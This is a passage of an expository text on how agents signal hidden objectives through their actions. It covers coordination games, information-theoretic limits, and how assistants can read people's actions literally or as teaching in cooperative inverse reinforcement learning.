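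Gossner, Hernandez and Neyman (2003), in *Online Matching Pennies*, answered this question for a simple game. A fair coin is tossed repeatedly. Before each toss, two players guess the result at the same time, and they win the round only if both are right. One of them, the forecaster, learns the whole sequence before play begins. The partner sees only past tosses and guesses. They can agree on a plan before the forecaster learns the sequence, but afterwards they can communicate only through their guesses. Each toss is like an objective that lasts for one round, and the forecaster has to use the same guesses both to match the current toss and to tell the partner about later ones.

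Without signalling, the forecaster guesses correctly every time, the partner can do no better than always guessing heads, and they win half the rounds. If they could talk freely before each toss, they would win every round.

*Online Matching Coins* (Finch, 2014) describes two simple schemes that fall between these limits. The easier one, slightly simplified, divides the rounds into pairs. In the first round of each pair, the forecaster ignores the current toss and guesses the result of the next one. In the second round, the partner copies that guess, the forecaster also guesses correctly, and they win. They also win the first round a quarter of the time by luck, since each has an even chance of being right. Their average win rate is (1/4 + 1)/2, or 5/8.

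The better scheme divides the tosses into blocks of three. In each block, the partner guesses the more common result all three times. If the block has two heads and a tail, the partner will be wrong about the tail, so the pair will lose that round whatever the forecaster does. The forecaster can therefore use that round to signal the majority in the next block. When all three tosses are the same, no round is already lost, and the forecaster signals in the third.

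Here are nine rounds of the scheme. The partner already knows that heads is the majority in the first block, and heads will also be the majority in the block that starts at round 10.

| Round | Toss | Partner | Forecaster | Won? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Heads | Heads | Heads | Yes |
| 2 | Tails | Heads | Heads (signal) | No |
| 3 | Heads | Heads | Heads | Yes |
| 4 | Heads | Heads | Heads | Yes |
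| 5 | Heads | Heads | Heads | Yes |
| 6 | Tails | Heads | Tails (signal) | No |
| 7 | Tails | Tails | Tails | Yes |
| 8 | Tails | Tails | Tails | Yes |
| 9 | Tails | Tails | Heads (signal) | No |

At the end of each block, the partner finds the toss that differed from the others and reads the forecaster's guess for that round. If all the tosses matched, the partner reads the guess for the third round instead. Signaling this way lost them a point only in round 9.

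Three blocks in four have a two-to-one split, and the players win exactly two rounds of those. In the remaining quarter they win the first two rounds for certain and the third half the time, since the next majority is as likely as not to match. The average is

3/4 × 2/3 + 1/4 × 5/6 = 17/24

or about 0.708.

### The best possible score

Longer blocks and cleverer codes do better still, up to a limit we can find by counting bits. All the randomness in the game comes from the coin, which supplies exactly 1 bit a round. (With a fixed objective, the person had only the entropy of the prior to reveal, but here every toss adds to the total.) Each round, the partner sees the toss and the forecaster's guess. Since the sequence of tosses determines the forecaster's guesses, the two together contain only 1 bit a round. So just before each round, someone who remembers everything so far must be, on average,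 exactly 1 bit uncertain about that pair. Someone who knew only what the partner was about to guess would be at least as uncertain.

Given the partner's guess, the toss and the forecaster's guess can combine in four ways. One of them wins the round. In the other three, the forecaster is wrong, the partner is wrong, or both are. Let x be the share of rounds won. The uncertainty is greatest if the three ways of losing are equally common, and it then comes to H(x) + (1 − x) log₂ 3, where H(x) is the entropy of winning with probability x and losing with probability 1 − x. This can't be less than 1 bit. It falls as x rises above 1/4, so the highest possible x satisfies

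H(x) + (1 − x) log₂ 3 = 1

which gives x ≈ 0.8107. Cuff and Zhao (2011), in *Coordination using Implicit Communication*, print the value as .82, but the solution of the equation is nearer to 0.81. The players can get as close to it as they like with long enough blocks. The three-round scheme already achieves about two thirds of the possible improvement over 1/2.

At the optimum, each of the three ways of losing accounts for about 6.3 per cent of rounds. In one, the partner is right and the forecaster makes a mistake on purpose. Strictly speaking, only these rounds are given up to reveal the objective. In the other two, which total about 12.6 per cent of rounds, the partner is wrong because giving up that many rounds still teaches it too little.

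### A condition for any game of this kind

Cuff and Zhao extend the result to any payoffs and any number of actions. Let X be the hidden fact in each round, A the informed player's action and B the partner's. The facts are independent from round to round, the informed player knows all of them in advance, and the partner sees only the informed player's past actions. The players want the combinations of X, A and B to occur with certain frequencies. They can achieve this, to any accuracy, if

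H(A | X, B) ≥ I(X; B)

and they can't if the inequality fails.

The right-hand side is the mutual information between the hidden fact and the partner's action, or the number of bits by which seeing one reduces uncertainty about the other. It is zero if the partner acts without regard to the fact, and 1 bit if the fact is a fair coin flip and the partner always matches it. The left-hand side is how uncertain someone would still be about the informed player's action if they already knew the fact and the partner's action. If the task determines the informed player's action in every case, this is zero, and the player can't use it to signal. In *Optimal Use of Communication Resources with Markovian Payoff Functions*, Wittur (2018) states the underlying principle, which is that the partner can't use more information than the informed player sends.

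In the matching game, both sides equal about 0.453 bits at the optimum. The forecaster sends 0.126 of these bits in the rounds that the partner gets wrong, where the forecaster's choice of heads or tails doesn't affect the payoff. It sends the other 0.327 in the rounds that the partner gets right, by deliberately making the wrong choice in about 7 per cent of them.

To show that the condition is sufficient, Cuff and Zhao use codes that work one block ahead.

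1. The players divide the game into long blocks of k rounds and choose a rate r, in bits per round, slightly above I(X; B).
2. They write a list of 2^(kr) random action sequences for the partner. With that many on the list, almost any block of facts will have at least one sequence that matches it as well as they need.
3. They sort the informed player's possible action sequences at random into 2^(kr) numbered bins.
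4. During each block, the informed player finds the sequence on the list that suits the next block. They then look in the bin with the same number for a sequence of their own that suits the current block, and play it.
5. At the end of the block, the partner works out which bin that sequence came from and plays the matching sequence from the list.

Step 4 works only if nearly every bin contains a suitable sequence. About 2^(kH(A | X, B)) of the informed player's sequences suit the current block, which is enough for nearly every bin to contain one if H(A | X, B) is greater than r.

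The proof that players can't do better generalizes the bit-counting argument from the matching game. It gives H(X) ≤ H(X, A | B), which becomes the condition above when the right-hand side is split into H(X | B) + H(A | X, B). The argument still holds if the partner can also see past facts, so a partner who never saw the tosses could, with the right code, win just as many rounds of the matching game. This is a little surprising, because in the three-round scheme the partner needs the tosses to tell which guess was the signal.

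A designer can find the best average payoff by maximising the expected payoff over all the frequencies that meet the condition. In the two-method game, suppose the objective is new every round, but the person knows the whole sequence in advance. They use a′ in a fraction q of rounds, spread over long blocks according to a code, with no connection to the current round's objective. This carries H(q) bits a round, and the assistant needs 1 − H(x) bits a round to choose the right follow-up with frequency x. Setting the two equal gives the figures below.

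| Plan | Rounds with a′ | Right follow-ups | Beats revealing nothing if ζ is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal each objective in its own round | 50% | 100% | 1 |
| Long blocks | 11% | 89% | 0.28 |
| Long blocks, very few signals | 1% | 67% | 0.06 |

With still fewer signals the threshold falls towards zero, so a person who knows their objectives far enough ahead can always gain something by signalling, however little the follow-up is worth. A rare action is cheap on average but tells the assistant a lot when it comes, because it could have come at so many other times. (These figures are slightly cautious, since they ignore the fact that the assistant also sees the current action before it responds.)

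A person can't realistically work from a list of 2^(kr) sequences, but the comparison between the first two rows is still useful. Requiring every action to reveal the current objective gives up more than four times as much as using a good code, for a gain of 11 percentage points.

The condition covers what the players could do if they agreed on a plan and kept to it. *Optimal Use of Communication Resources* (Neyman, Gossner and Hernandez, 2006) also characterises the payoffs that players can reach in equilibrium and compares them with those they could reach if sending messages did not lower their payoffs.

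*Coordination in Distributed Networks via Coded Actions with Application to Power Control* (Larrousse, Lasaulce and Bloch, 2015) extends the condition to partners who can't see actions clearly. If the partner sees only a noisy signal Y of the action, I(A; Y | X, B) replaces H(A | X, B), so the informed player's freedom to vary its actions counts only as far as the partner can detect the variation through the noise. The paper applies this to two radio transmitters that share a channel, one of which knows how good the channel will be for each. That transmitter can set its power high or low in one period to tell the other about the next. This is the same scheme as in the 5/8 example, and it needs only one period of foresight.

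### Sending a message through a task

Most tasks leave some choices open. A person who walks diagonally across a grid of streets can make the turns in many different orders without walking further. Sokota and colleagues use these open choices to send messages through tasks with many steps. Their sender learns a message, then performs a task such as playing a video game. The receiver watches the whole performance and guesses the message.

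The method has two stages. In the first, a program learns to perform the task while varying its actions. It maximises reward plus α times the entropy of its actions, where α is a number the designer sets. The resulting policy picks at random among actions that are about equally good and avoids those that are much worse. The higher α is, the more reward the policy gives up for variety.

In the second stage, the message replaces the random draws. Suppose four messages are equally likely and the policy would go left or right with equal probability. The sender goes left for the first two messages and right for the other two. To someone who doesn't know the message, left and right are still equally likely, but the receiver can rule out two of the four messages. At the next open choice, the sender splits the remaining two. If the policy had favoured left by three to one, the sender would have gone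 left for three of the messages and right for the fourth, which conveys 0.81 bits instead of 1.

In general, the sender needs to pair messages with actions so that both keep their original probabilities and the action says as much as possible about the message. The information conveyed is

I(M; A) = H(M) + H(A) − H(M, A)

where M is the message. The receiver's present belief fixes H(M) and the policy fixes H(A), so the sender has to make the joint entropy H(M, A) as small as possible. Finding the exact minimum is computationally hard, but a fast approximation comes within one bit of it.

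The formula also explains why the randomness in a good policy can be used to send information. An action can't convey more bits than its own entropy, so a policy that chooses between two good moves with equal probability can convey up to one bit, while one that always does the same thing in the same situation conveys nothing. Because the sender keeps the policy's probabilities, the average reward over all messages is the same as it would be without a message, though it may be higher or lower for a particular message. The only reward lost is what the policy gave up for variety in the first stage, which may be none.

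Sokota and colleagues first tested this on a 4 × 4 grid, where the sender had eight steps to get from one corner to the opposite one. There are 20 shortest routes of six moves, and the two spare steps allow many more. They compared their method with an ordinary learning program that was rewarded both for reaching the corner and for being understood by a receiver that always drew the correct inference. With 8 or 32 possible messages, both methods did well. With 128, the ordinary program conveyed its message only slightly more than half the time, while the new method stayed at or near the best possible result on both goals.

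They then sent black-and-white pictures through two standard control tasks. In Cartpole, where the player balances a pole on a moving cart, the picture had 16 × 16 pixels, or 256 bits. In the video game Pong it had 22 × 22, or 484 bits, which allows more than 10¹⁴⁵ different pictures. At suitable settings of α, the receiver recovered every pixel and the sender still got the top score.

When the environment sometimes replaced the sender's action with a random one, the Cartpole player kept its full score, but the picture it sent contained errors. The Pong player sent its picture intact but lost points, and it won about 80 per cent of games when 5 per cent of its actions were replaced. When 50 per cent were replaced, both the play and the pictures were poor.

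These figures don't measure how much an assistant could learn about someone's objective by watching them play Pong. The receiver knows the sender's policy and the exact procedure for pairing messages with actions, so it can retrace every step. An assistant watching a person knows neither. Without that knowledge, the play looks ordinary, which is why Sokota and colleagues suggest using the method for secret communication. The message is also a picture, which has no effect on which moves are good in Pong, whereas a person's objective usually affects which actions are good for them. That can make an objective easier to read, because the person may reveal it just by taking their best action. It can also make the objective harder to signal, if the action that would identify it is a bad one for someone who has it.

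### Whether people pay the price

In *Endogenous vs. Exogenous Transmission of Information* (2013), García-Gallego, Hernández-Rojas and Rodrigo-González had 90 pairs of students play the 55-round matching game twice. Sixty pairs could chat online for three minutes before each game, and the other thirty couldn't. In *Efficient coordination in the lab* (2019), the same researchers calculated that the three-round majority scheme is the best block code for a game of this length and would win about 39 rounds on average.

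Pairs who couldn't chat won an average of 26.2 rounds, fewer than the 27.5 they would expect to win if the partner guessed heads every time. García-Gallego and colleagues see signs of communication, because some forecasters made what looked like deliberate mistakes and some partners seemed to respond. Yet even the five pairs who seemed to be signalling in the first game averaged only 31.6, and a partner could have won 32 in that game by making the same guess every round. So there is little evidence that people can invent a useful code for this game while playing it.

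Pairs who could chat won 31.9 on average, and the best pair won 44. Three minutes of talk about a code helped these players far more than 55 rounds of practice did. In one session, 21 of the 30 pairs used a signal in their second game and averaged 38.3, compared with 31 for the better constant guess. Most codes were simple. A typical pair agreed to keep guessing 1 until the forecaster switched to 0 at the start of a long run of zeros, and then to switch together. Only two of the 30 pairs agreed to use a deliberate mistake as a signal, which is the idea behind the best schemes, and they averaged 42.5.

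People may do better at signalling through movement, which they practise all their lives. Someone carrying a table with a friend may exaggerate a turn to show which way they mean to go. *Human Sensorimotor Communication* defines this signalling as deliberately changing one's behaviour to inform a partner, and notes that people adjust it to how uncertain the partner is.

Leibfried, Grau-Moya and Braun (2015), in *Signaling equilibria in sensorimotor interactions*, tested this with a task in which two people jointly moved a point around a plane, each controlling one dimension. One of them knew where a hidden target was and the other wanted to know. The informed player could reveal the target by how they moved, but at a cost, which the researchers varied along with the other player's uncertainty. Some pairs settled into separating play and others into pooling, as signalling theory predicts.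 People signalled less when it cost more or when their partner was less uncertain to begin with.

We would expect the effect of effort from the two-method game. The effect of uncertainty is less obvious, because in that game the threshold stays at 1 whatever the prior, as long as the slower method stands for the rarer objective. But suppose that signalling either objective takes an effort worth 1, and that the assistant already gives one objective a probability p of at least 1/2. Signalling then takes that effort every time but prevents a mistake only 1 − p of the time. It is worthwhile only if ζ is above 1/(1 − p), which is 2 at even odds and 10 when the assistant is 90 per cent sure. So whether uncertainty matters depends on whether the person can signal one of the objectives without extra effort.

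### Actions in place of talk

In the two-method game, the assistant sees the person's action before it responds. If both have to act at the same time, revealing θ through an action has a different drawback. The assistant can't predict an action that depends on θ, so it may fail to match it.

*Cooperation Dynamics in Repeated Games of Adverse Selection* (Escobar and Llanes, 2016) studies long relationships of this kind, in which talking is impossible or forbidden. For example, two colleagues might each choose between two offices every morning. One knows which office suits the day's work, and the other only wants to be in the same place. If they choose different offices, both get nothing. If they choose the same one, the informed colleague gets 1, plus α if it is the right office, and the other gets β. The right office stays the same from one day to the next with probability λ, which is at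 least 1/2.

The informed colleague can reveal the state by always going to the right office, while the other goes where the first went the day before. They then miss each other whenever the right office changes. Alternatively, both can go to the same office every day, which is the right one half the time. With very patient players, the pair's average daily totals are:

| | Total | With α = 2, β = 1, λ = 0.9 |
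|---|---|---|
| Informed colleague reveals the state | λ(1 + α + β) | 3.6 |
| Both always go to the same office | 1 + α/2 + β | 3 |
| Both know the state | 1 + α + β | 4 |

With these values of α and β, revealing is better when λ is above 3/4. Revealing is more attractive when the right office matters more and when the state lasts longer, because each disclosure then stays useful for longer. It is less attractive when the uninformed colleague cares more about not being left alone.

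Patience doesn't close the gap between 3.6 and 4, because the loss recurs every time the state changes. When the objective was fixed, the loss happened only once, so a patient person could treat it as negligible. Interacting more often does help. If the right office changes about once in ten days, colleagues who choose once a day miss each other on a tenth of their choices. If they could choose again every hour of an eight-hour day, they would miss each other on about one choice in eighty. Escobar and Llanes show, in a related game about cooperation, that the losses from private information nearly disappear as interactions become very frequent.

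When interests conflict, the uninformed player also has to guard against signals that are merely excuses. Escobar and Llanes give the example of First World War trench soldiers, who often refrained from attacking as long as the other side did too. Commanders sometimes ordered raids, and the enemy couldn't tell an ordered raid from a betrayal. Talking across the lines was severely punished, so the soldiers had to show by their actions when the commanders had gone and the truce could resume. Similarly, when two firms collude on prices, the one that knows demand has risen must raise its price first and lose sales until the other follows.

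In the equilibria that Escobar and Llanes construct, the uninformed player forgives hostile actions but keeps count of them. An occasional price cut or raid could be an honest signal that circumstances have changed. If such actions come more often than real changes would explain, the uninformed player stops treating them as information and retaliates.

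## Decide whether to read actions as work or as teaching

Someone who gives up payoff to reveal an objective is counting on the assistant to notice. An assistant that reads actions literally infers the objective as if the person acted alone and ignored the assistant. One that reads them as teaching assumes the person chose the action partly to inform it. (The papers call such a person pedagogic and such an assistant pragmatic.) The same action can support different conclusions under the two readings, so an assistant that picks the wrong one may confidently do the wrong thing.

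### One of each

In the office-supplies example of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, θ is the weight on paperclips. The person makes two items, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. We assumed earlier that the person makes one of each whenever θ is between 1/3 and 2/3, but for which values of θ should they do so?

A person who considers only their own two items values two staples at 2(1 − θ), two paperclips at 2θ, and one of each at 1. One of each matches the best alternative only when θ is exactly 1/2. A robot that reads the choice literally therefore takes two staples to mean that θ is below 1/2, and makes 90 staples. It takes one of each to mean that θ is 1/2, and makes 50 of each, which is worth 50, while 90 of either kind would be worth 45.

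Now suppose the person knows how the robot will respond, and θ is below 1/2. Two staples followed by the robot's 90 are worth 92(1 − θ). One of each followed by 50 of each is worth 1 + 50 = 51, whatever θ is. One of each is better when

92(1 − θ) < 51

which means θ above 41/92, or about 0.446. By symmetry it stays better up to 51/92, or about 0.554. At θ = 0.49, the figures are:

| The person makes | Worth of the person's items | Worth of the robot's items | Total |
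|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 45.9 | 46.92 |
| One of each | 1 | 50 | 51 |

The person gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. Averaged over all values of θ, though, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because it changes the outcome in just the middle 11 per cent of the range. Teaching over too wide a range can be worse than not teaching. If the person makes one of each across the whole middle third, the average falls to 68.1.

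Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the example to prove that when a robot reads actions literally, assuming that people act as if alone, people may do better by acting differently, which would make the assumption false. In this game, the error doesn't change what the robot makes. A robot that read actions as teaching would take one of each to mean that θ is between 0.446 and 0.554, and it would also make 50 of each. The literal reader's belief that θ is exactly 1/2 is usually false, but that matters only if the robot later uses the belief for a different job.

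Their grid simulations suggest that a robot that reads actions literally is easiest to teach when it expects the person to make some mistakes. When the robot expected none, it predicted the same path for many objectives, so the person could not show it which one was right. A robot that expected random behaviour learned nothing.

### A ceiling on what a literal reader can believe

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac give an example in which the literal reading does harm. A person and a robot take turns placing four blocks to build one of two shapes, and only the person knows which. The person has placed the first block and the robot has put the second on top of it, so each has one block left. The low shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, while the tall shape needs one at the side and one on top, in either order. Both players gain 1 point for each correct block and lose 1 point for each wrong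 one.

| Person's block, then robot's | Payoff if the person wants the low shape | Payoff if the person wants the tall shape |
|---|---|---|
| Side, side | 2 | 0 |
| Side, top | 0 | 2 |
| Top, side | 0 | 2 |
| Top, top | −2 | 0 |

Someone building the low shape alone would always put the next block at the side. Someone building the tall shape alone could put it in either place, so a literal reader assumes that they pick at random. If the robot's prior for the low shape is b and it sees a block go to the side, its belief in the low shape becomes

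b / (b + (1 − b)/2) = 2b / (1 + b)

With a prior of 0.25, this is 0.4. The robot still gives the tall shape the higher probability, so it puts its own block on top and completes that shape. If the person had put their block on top, the robot would have been certain of the tall shape and completed it using the side. A person who wants the low shape therefore can't get it, whatever they do. The same is true for any prior below 1/3, where 2b/(1 + b) is less than 1/2.

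The formula gives a ceiling because it assumes that the person never makes a mistake, so trusting the person more can't raise it. More generally, suppose the action the robot saw is one of k equally good actions for the true goal and one of m for the alternative. The robot's belief in the true goal then can't exceed mb / (mb + k(1 − b)). This belief stays below 1 whenever the same action would also have been best for another goal.

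Some behaviour could distinguish these objectives. If the robot saw the person choose the side again in the same position, its belief would reach 0.57 and it would build the low shape. But the person has only one block left, and the robot acts before it gets more evidence.

### Four levels of reasoning

To get past the ceiling, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot reason through a short chain of imagined players, which they label by level:

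- H0 is a person who acts as if alone.
- R1 is a literal robot, which interprets every action as H0's.
- H2 is a person who predicts how R1 will respond and chooses accordingly.
- R3 is a robot that interprets every action as H2's. This is the robot they propose to build.

Let x be the probability that R1 uses the side after the person does, and y the probability that it uses the top after the person does. The payoff table then gives H2's expected payoffs:

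| | Person uses the side | Person uses the top |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the low shape | 2x | −2y |
| Wants the tall shape | 2(1 − x) | 2(1 − y) |

At a prior of 0.25, a flawless R1 always completes the tall shape, so x and y are both zero. H2 would then have no reason to prefer either action under either goal, and the reasoning would stop there. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac therefore have H2 imagine that R1 sometimes picks the worse response, more often when the two responses are close in value. At the noise setting they use in most calculations (βᴿ = 1), x is about 0.40 because R1 is unsure what to do after seeing a block at the side, while y is only about 0.12 because R1 has no doubt after seeing a block on top.

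| | Person uses the side | Person uses the top |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the low shape | 0.80 | −0.24 |
| Wants the tall shape | 1.20 | 1.76 |

Each shape now has its own best action. Someone who wants the tall shape should put a block on top, since a block at the side might lead the robot to make a mistake. If R3 sees a block at the side, it can infer that the person wants the low shape, so its belief goes to 1 and it finishes that shape. If it sees a block on top, it finishes the tall one. Either way, both players get 2, the most they could get if the robot had known the goal from the start. This works from any prior strictly between 0 and 1.

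Their algorithm, Pragmatic-Pedagogic Best Response, checks whether a given game can be solved like this:

1. Find H0's best actions under each goal.
2. Work out R1's belief and its noisy response after each action.
3. Use those responses to find H2's best actions under each goal.
4. Report failure if some action is best for two different goals.
5. Report failure if any of these actions would leave the pair with less than they could earn if the robot already knew the goal.
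6. Otherwise, return the list of actions for each goal. The robot looks up the action it sees and helps with the matching goal.

The computation grows only in proportion to the number of goals times the number of actions for each player. Step 5 requires that the person can signal every goal without giving anything up. When a game passes, the resulting strategies are the best possible for the whole game, because no person and robot can do better than a pair in which the robot knows the goal from the start. The strategies are therefore also an equilibrium.

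Many games fail that test. In the two-method game, H0 would use the faster method under both objectives, so R1's response gives H2 no reason to connect the slower method with either objective. Even if the players had a code, the person would lose 1 by using the slower method. The office-supplies game also fails, but only by the 0.02 that the person gives up at θ = 0.49.

R3's certainty also depends on a nearly perfect person. Let βᴴ measure how reliably H2 picks the better action. With a prior of 0.25 and R1's noise as before, their formulas give these figures:

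| βᴴ | How often someone who wants the tall shape uses the side | R3's belief in the low shape after seeing the side |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 36% | 0.40 |
| 2 | 24% | 0.55 |
| 5 | 6% | 0.86 |
| 10 | 0.4% | 0.99 |

At the lowest setting, the teaching reader does no better than the literal one. The person also has to be more reliable if they imagine a more precise R1. As R1's noise shrinks, x and y approach zero and the difference between H2's options shrinks exponentially, so βᴴ has to grow exponentially to compensate.

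When one action is best for several goals, the robot can narrow the goals down but not identify one. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call this split leverage and leave it to later work. Their evidence consists of proofs and calculations for the block game, so it doesn't show whether real people would reason like H2.

### If the person isn't teaching

A robot has to choose how to read a person's actions without knowing whether the person is simply working or trying to teach it. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) prove that mistaking ordinary work for teaching is at least as bad as mistaking teaching for ordinary work, in any game where both players receive the same payoff.

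In their example, a robot has to infer whether it may cross the grass by watching where a person walks. A person who knows the grass is allowed, and isn't thinking about the robot, uses the grass or the pavement equally often. A person who is teaching always uses the grass, to show that it's allowed. Suppose the robot starts at even odds and sees the person use the pavement. The chance that the grass is allowed falls to 1/3 under the literal reading and to zero under the teaching reading. A robot that wrongly uses the literal reading still moves its estimate in the right direction, though not far enough, while one that wrongly uses the teaching reading rules out something that is true a third of the time.

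The proof compares four pairings:

- With a person who teaches, the teaching reading does at least as well as the literal one, because the robot using it gives its best response to teaching.
- With a literal robot, a person who teaches does at least as well as one who acts as if alone. Milli and Dragan assume only that teaching is some improvement, so the teacher can be far from perfect.
- With a person who acts as if alone, the literal reading does at least as well as the teaching one, because it is the best response to such a person.

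Together, these results show that a literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with a non-teacher. With a non-teacher, it does at least as well as a robot that reads actions as teaching.

We can check this in the block game. With a prior of 0.25 and otherwise flawless players, the average payoffs are:

| | Person teaches | Person acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Robot uses the teaching reading | 2 | 1.25 |
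| Robot uses the literal reading | 1.5 | 1.5 |

The 1.25 comes from people who want the tall shape but happen to start at the side. The robot interprets starting at the side as a request for the low shape and builds that instead.

In reply, Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that reading actions as teaching has an advantage even when the robot's model of the person is wrong, because the robot responds more to what the person does. This gives the person more control over the outcome and reduces the literal robot's overconfidence. The block game supports the point about control. The robot that reads actions as teaching will build any of the shapes for a person who knows which action to use, whereas the literal robot never builds the low shape. But this control is of little use to a person who doesn't know they have it. If they casually put a block at the side, they get the wrong shape because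 the robot is so responsive.

Both arguments are sound, and which one matters more depends on how many people teach. If a share q of them do, the teaching reading averages 2q + (1 + b)(1 − q) in the block game. For priors below 1/3, the literal reading averages 2(1 − b). The teaching reading is better when

q > (1 − 3b) / (1 − b)

At a prior of 0.25, one person in three has to teach before the robot does better by reading actions as teaching. At a prior of 0.1, the share rises to 78 per cent, because far more people want the tall shape and the robot may misread each careless one. Above a prior of 1/3, the robot makes the same moves under both readings, so the choice doesn't matter.

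### What people do when they know someone is learning

People do act differently when they are teaching. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, model a teacher who picks a demonstration j for a reward function R with probability proportional to

P(R | j)^α

where P(R | j) is the belief a literal observer would reach, and α measures how strongly the teacher favours the clearest demonstrations. They illustrate the idea with someone who wants to teach what an even number is. Showing the learner 2 three times would be accurate, but the learner would probably conclude that the rule was "the number 2". Showing 2, 18 and 202 prevents that mistake.

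In the first experiment, 59 people recruited online moved around a grid with three possible goals. Some only had to reach the right goal. Others had to show a partner where it was, and earned a bonus based on how well the partner did. Two of the goals could be approached in a way that made the destination clearer, because it was less consistent with heading somewhere else. People who were showing a partner took the clearer approach 1.82 times out of 3 on average, compared with 1.05 for those just doing the task, even though arriving at the goal would have revealed it anyway. Those showing a partner also swerved more on the way to the third goal, which the model hadn't predicted.

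The second experiment, with 58 people, is closer to learning someone's values. The grid had orange, purple and cyan tiles, and each colour was either safe or lost the player 2 points, so there were eight possible reward functions. One group crossed the grid for points. The other group was told that a learner would watch them and then cross a different grid, and that the learner's points would be added to their own bonus. This second group wandered back and forth between the safe colours, revisiting tiles 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the first group. The two groups won about the same number of points. Ho and colleagues then gave the paths to a standard literal algorithm, which recovered the true rewards better from the second group's paths than from the first's.

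Milli and Dragan used the paths from this second experiment to compare the two readings. As their theorem predicts, a teaching reader did significantly worse with people who were just crossing the grid than a literal reader did with people who were trying to teach. The teaching reader also did slightly worse than the literal one with people who were trying to teach, though the difference wasn't statistically significant. In simulations where people followed the teaching model exactly, the teaching reader did better.

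One explanation is that many people who mean to teach don't do it consistently. The literal model was the better fit for 89.7 per cent of the people who were just doing the task, but the teaching model was the better fit for only 70.0 per cent of those who were showing. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population in which 70 per cent taught, the teaching reader's accuracy fell to 90 per cent, while the literal reader's hardly changed. The teaching reader would still have been more accurate than the literal reader, so real people must also depart from the model in ways that nobody has identified. This evidence comes from one small grid and one model of teaching, but the model was good by the standards of the field, and its settings had already been chosen to match these demonstrations.

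Milli and Dragan suggest helping people teach instead of making the robot's inferences more elaborate. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026) takes this approach with a real robot arm on a tabletop. Its user study compares the demonstrations people give after a bare request, after watching the robot act on what it has learned so far, and after an explanation of what the robot has misunderstood. The hypothesis is that the explanation leads to the most useful demonstrations.

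### Solving larger games

The block game is small enough to solve by hand, but computing the best pair of strategies in a larger assistance game is hard. The original method searched over complete rules for the person, each assigning an action to every objective. With four actions and six objectives, it had to check 4⁶, or 4,096, rules at every step for each action the robot might take.

*An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) shows how to avoid this search. Because the person knows the objective, if the robot's plan already includes its response to each action, the best action under each objective follows directly and the other rules can be ignored. In a cooking game with two ingredients and three possible recipes, this reduced the time for an exact solution from 395 seconds to 0.11. With four recipes,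 the old method ran out of memory, while the new one took 0.16 seconds. The new method also works for a person who makes mistakes, as long as their choices depend on how good each action is.

In some of the solutions, the person teaches the robot what they want. In one game, the person wants either a sandwich, made from meat and two portions of bread, or a soup, made from meat, bread and two portions of tomato. The robot begins by preparing meat. A person who wants soup then prepares tomatoes, and one who wants a sandwich does nothing for a turn. Preparing bread would be more useful than waiting, but it wouldn't show which dish the person wants, because both recipes include it. The robot can infer from the pause that the person wants a sandwich, since a person who wanted soup would have started on the tomatoes. When both players used the literal approach, they failed to make the right dish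 up to half the time.

Malik and colleagues also simulated mismatched pairs, with three ingredients and four recipes. Leaving aside mistakes, the share of meals that came out right was:

| | Person teaches | Person acts as if alone |
|---|---|---|
| Robot uses the teaching reading | 100% | 74% |
| Robot uses the literal reading | 100% | 70% |

The person's behaviour made a large difference to the results, while the robot's way of interpreting it made almost none. A literal reading can't really do worse when the person acts as if alone, so the gap between 70 and 74 per cent is presumably noise. This fits Milli and Dragan's suggestion that improving the teaching helps more than improving how the robot interprets it.

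A pilot study with 12 people gave slightly more support to reading actions as teaching. Each person cooked with both kinds of robot and knew which one read their actions as teaching. That robot did significantly better when there were five possible recipes, and about the same when there were two, three or four. Ten of the twelve people preferred it. Many said they behaved the same way with both robots, and one had picked ingredients "to eliminate the wrong recipes as quickly as possible". But ten of the participants had a technical background, which may have made them unusually good at teaching a robot.

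*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which a person builds a house in Minecraft, a video game about building with blocks, and an assistant that can't see the plan tries to help. There are more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible houses, whereas earlier assistance games had fewer than 20 possible goals. Each correct change to the structure earns 1 point and each wrong one loses 1.

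Assistants trained with PPO, a standard method of learning by trial and error, mostly learned to do nothing, because an assistant that doesn't know the plan usually gets blocks wrong. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore separated working out the goal from acting on it. Their program, AssistanceZero, uses a neural network to predict which block belongs in each position and what the person will do next. It then uses those predictions to search ahead through possible moves, as the game-playing program AlphaZero does. With the same simulated person, the best assistant trained with PPO built 7 per cent of the house and AssistanceZero built 27 per cent.

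To train the assistant, they needed a model of how people build, so they compared eight. Two simply pursued the goal as well as they could. Three imitated recordings of five people, who had built some houses alone and some with a human helper. The other three combined imitation with planning. The best model of each kind, together with the other goal-seeking one, compares with real people as follows:

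| Model of the person | Error in predicting people's actions when building alone (cross-entropy) | Share of the house built after 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-seeking, trained by PPO | 12.23 | 99% |
| Goal-seeking, trained by AlphaZero | 6.85 | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 41% |
| Imitation with planning | 1.98 | 75% |
| Real people | – | 80% |

The two goal-seeking models produced the worst assistants. One of them approximated Boltzmann rationality, the usual assumption behind the literal reading. The models that combined imitation with planning produced the best assistants overall, so Laidlaw and colleagues used one to train their final assistant.

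Sixteen people then built a house alone, with the AssistanceZero assistant, with an assistant trained to imitate an expert human helper, and with the expert. They rated the AssistanceZero assistant 3.1 out of 5 for helpfulness, the imitator 1.7 and the expert 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with the AssistanceZero assistant than alone. They were most impressed by how it learned from corrections. If it built a wall too high and the person removed one block, it would work out the right height and remove the other extra blocks.

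This approach doesn't require choosing between the two readings in advance. The assistant learns to respond to behaviour like that in the recordings, so if the recorded people were teaching their helper, it can learn to make use of such teaching. But people may treat a new assistant differently from the human helper in the recordings.

### Choosing a reading

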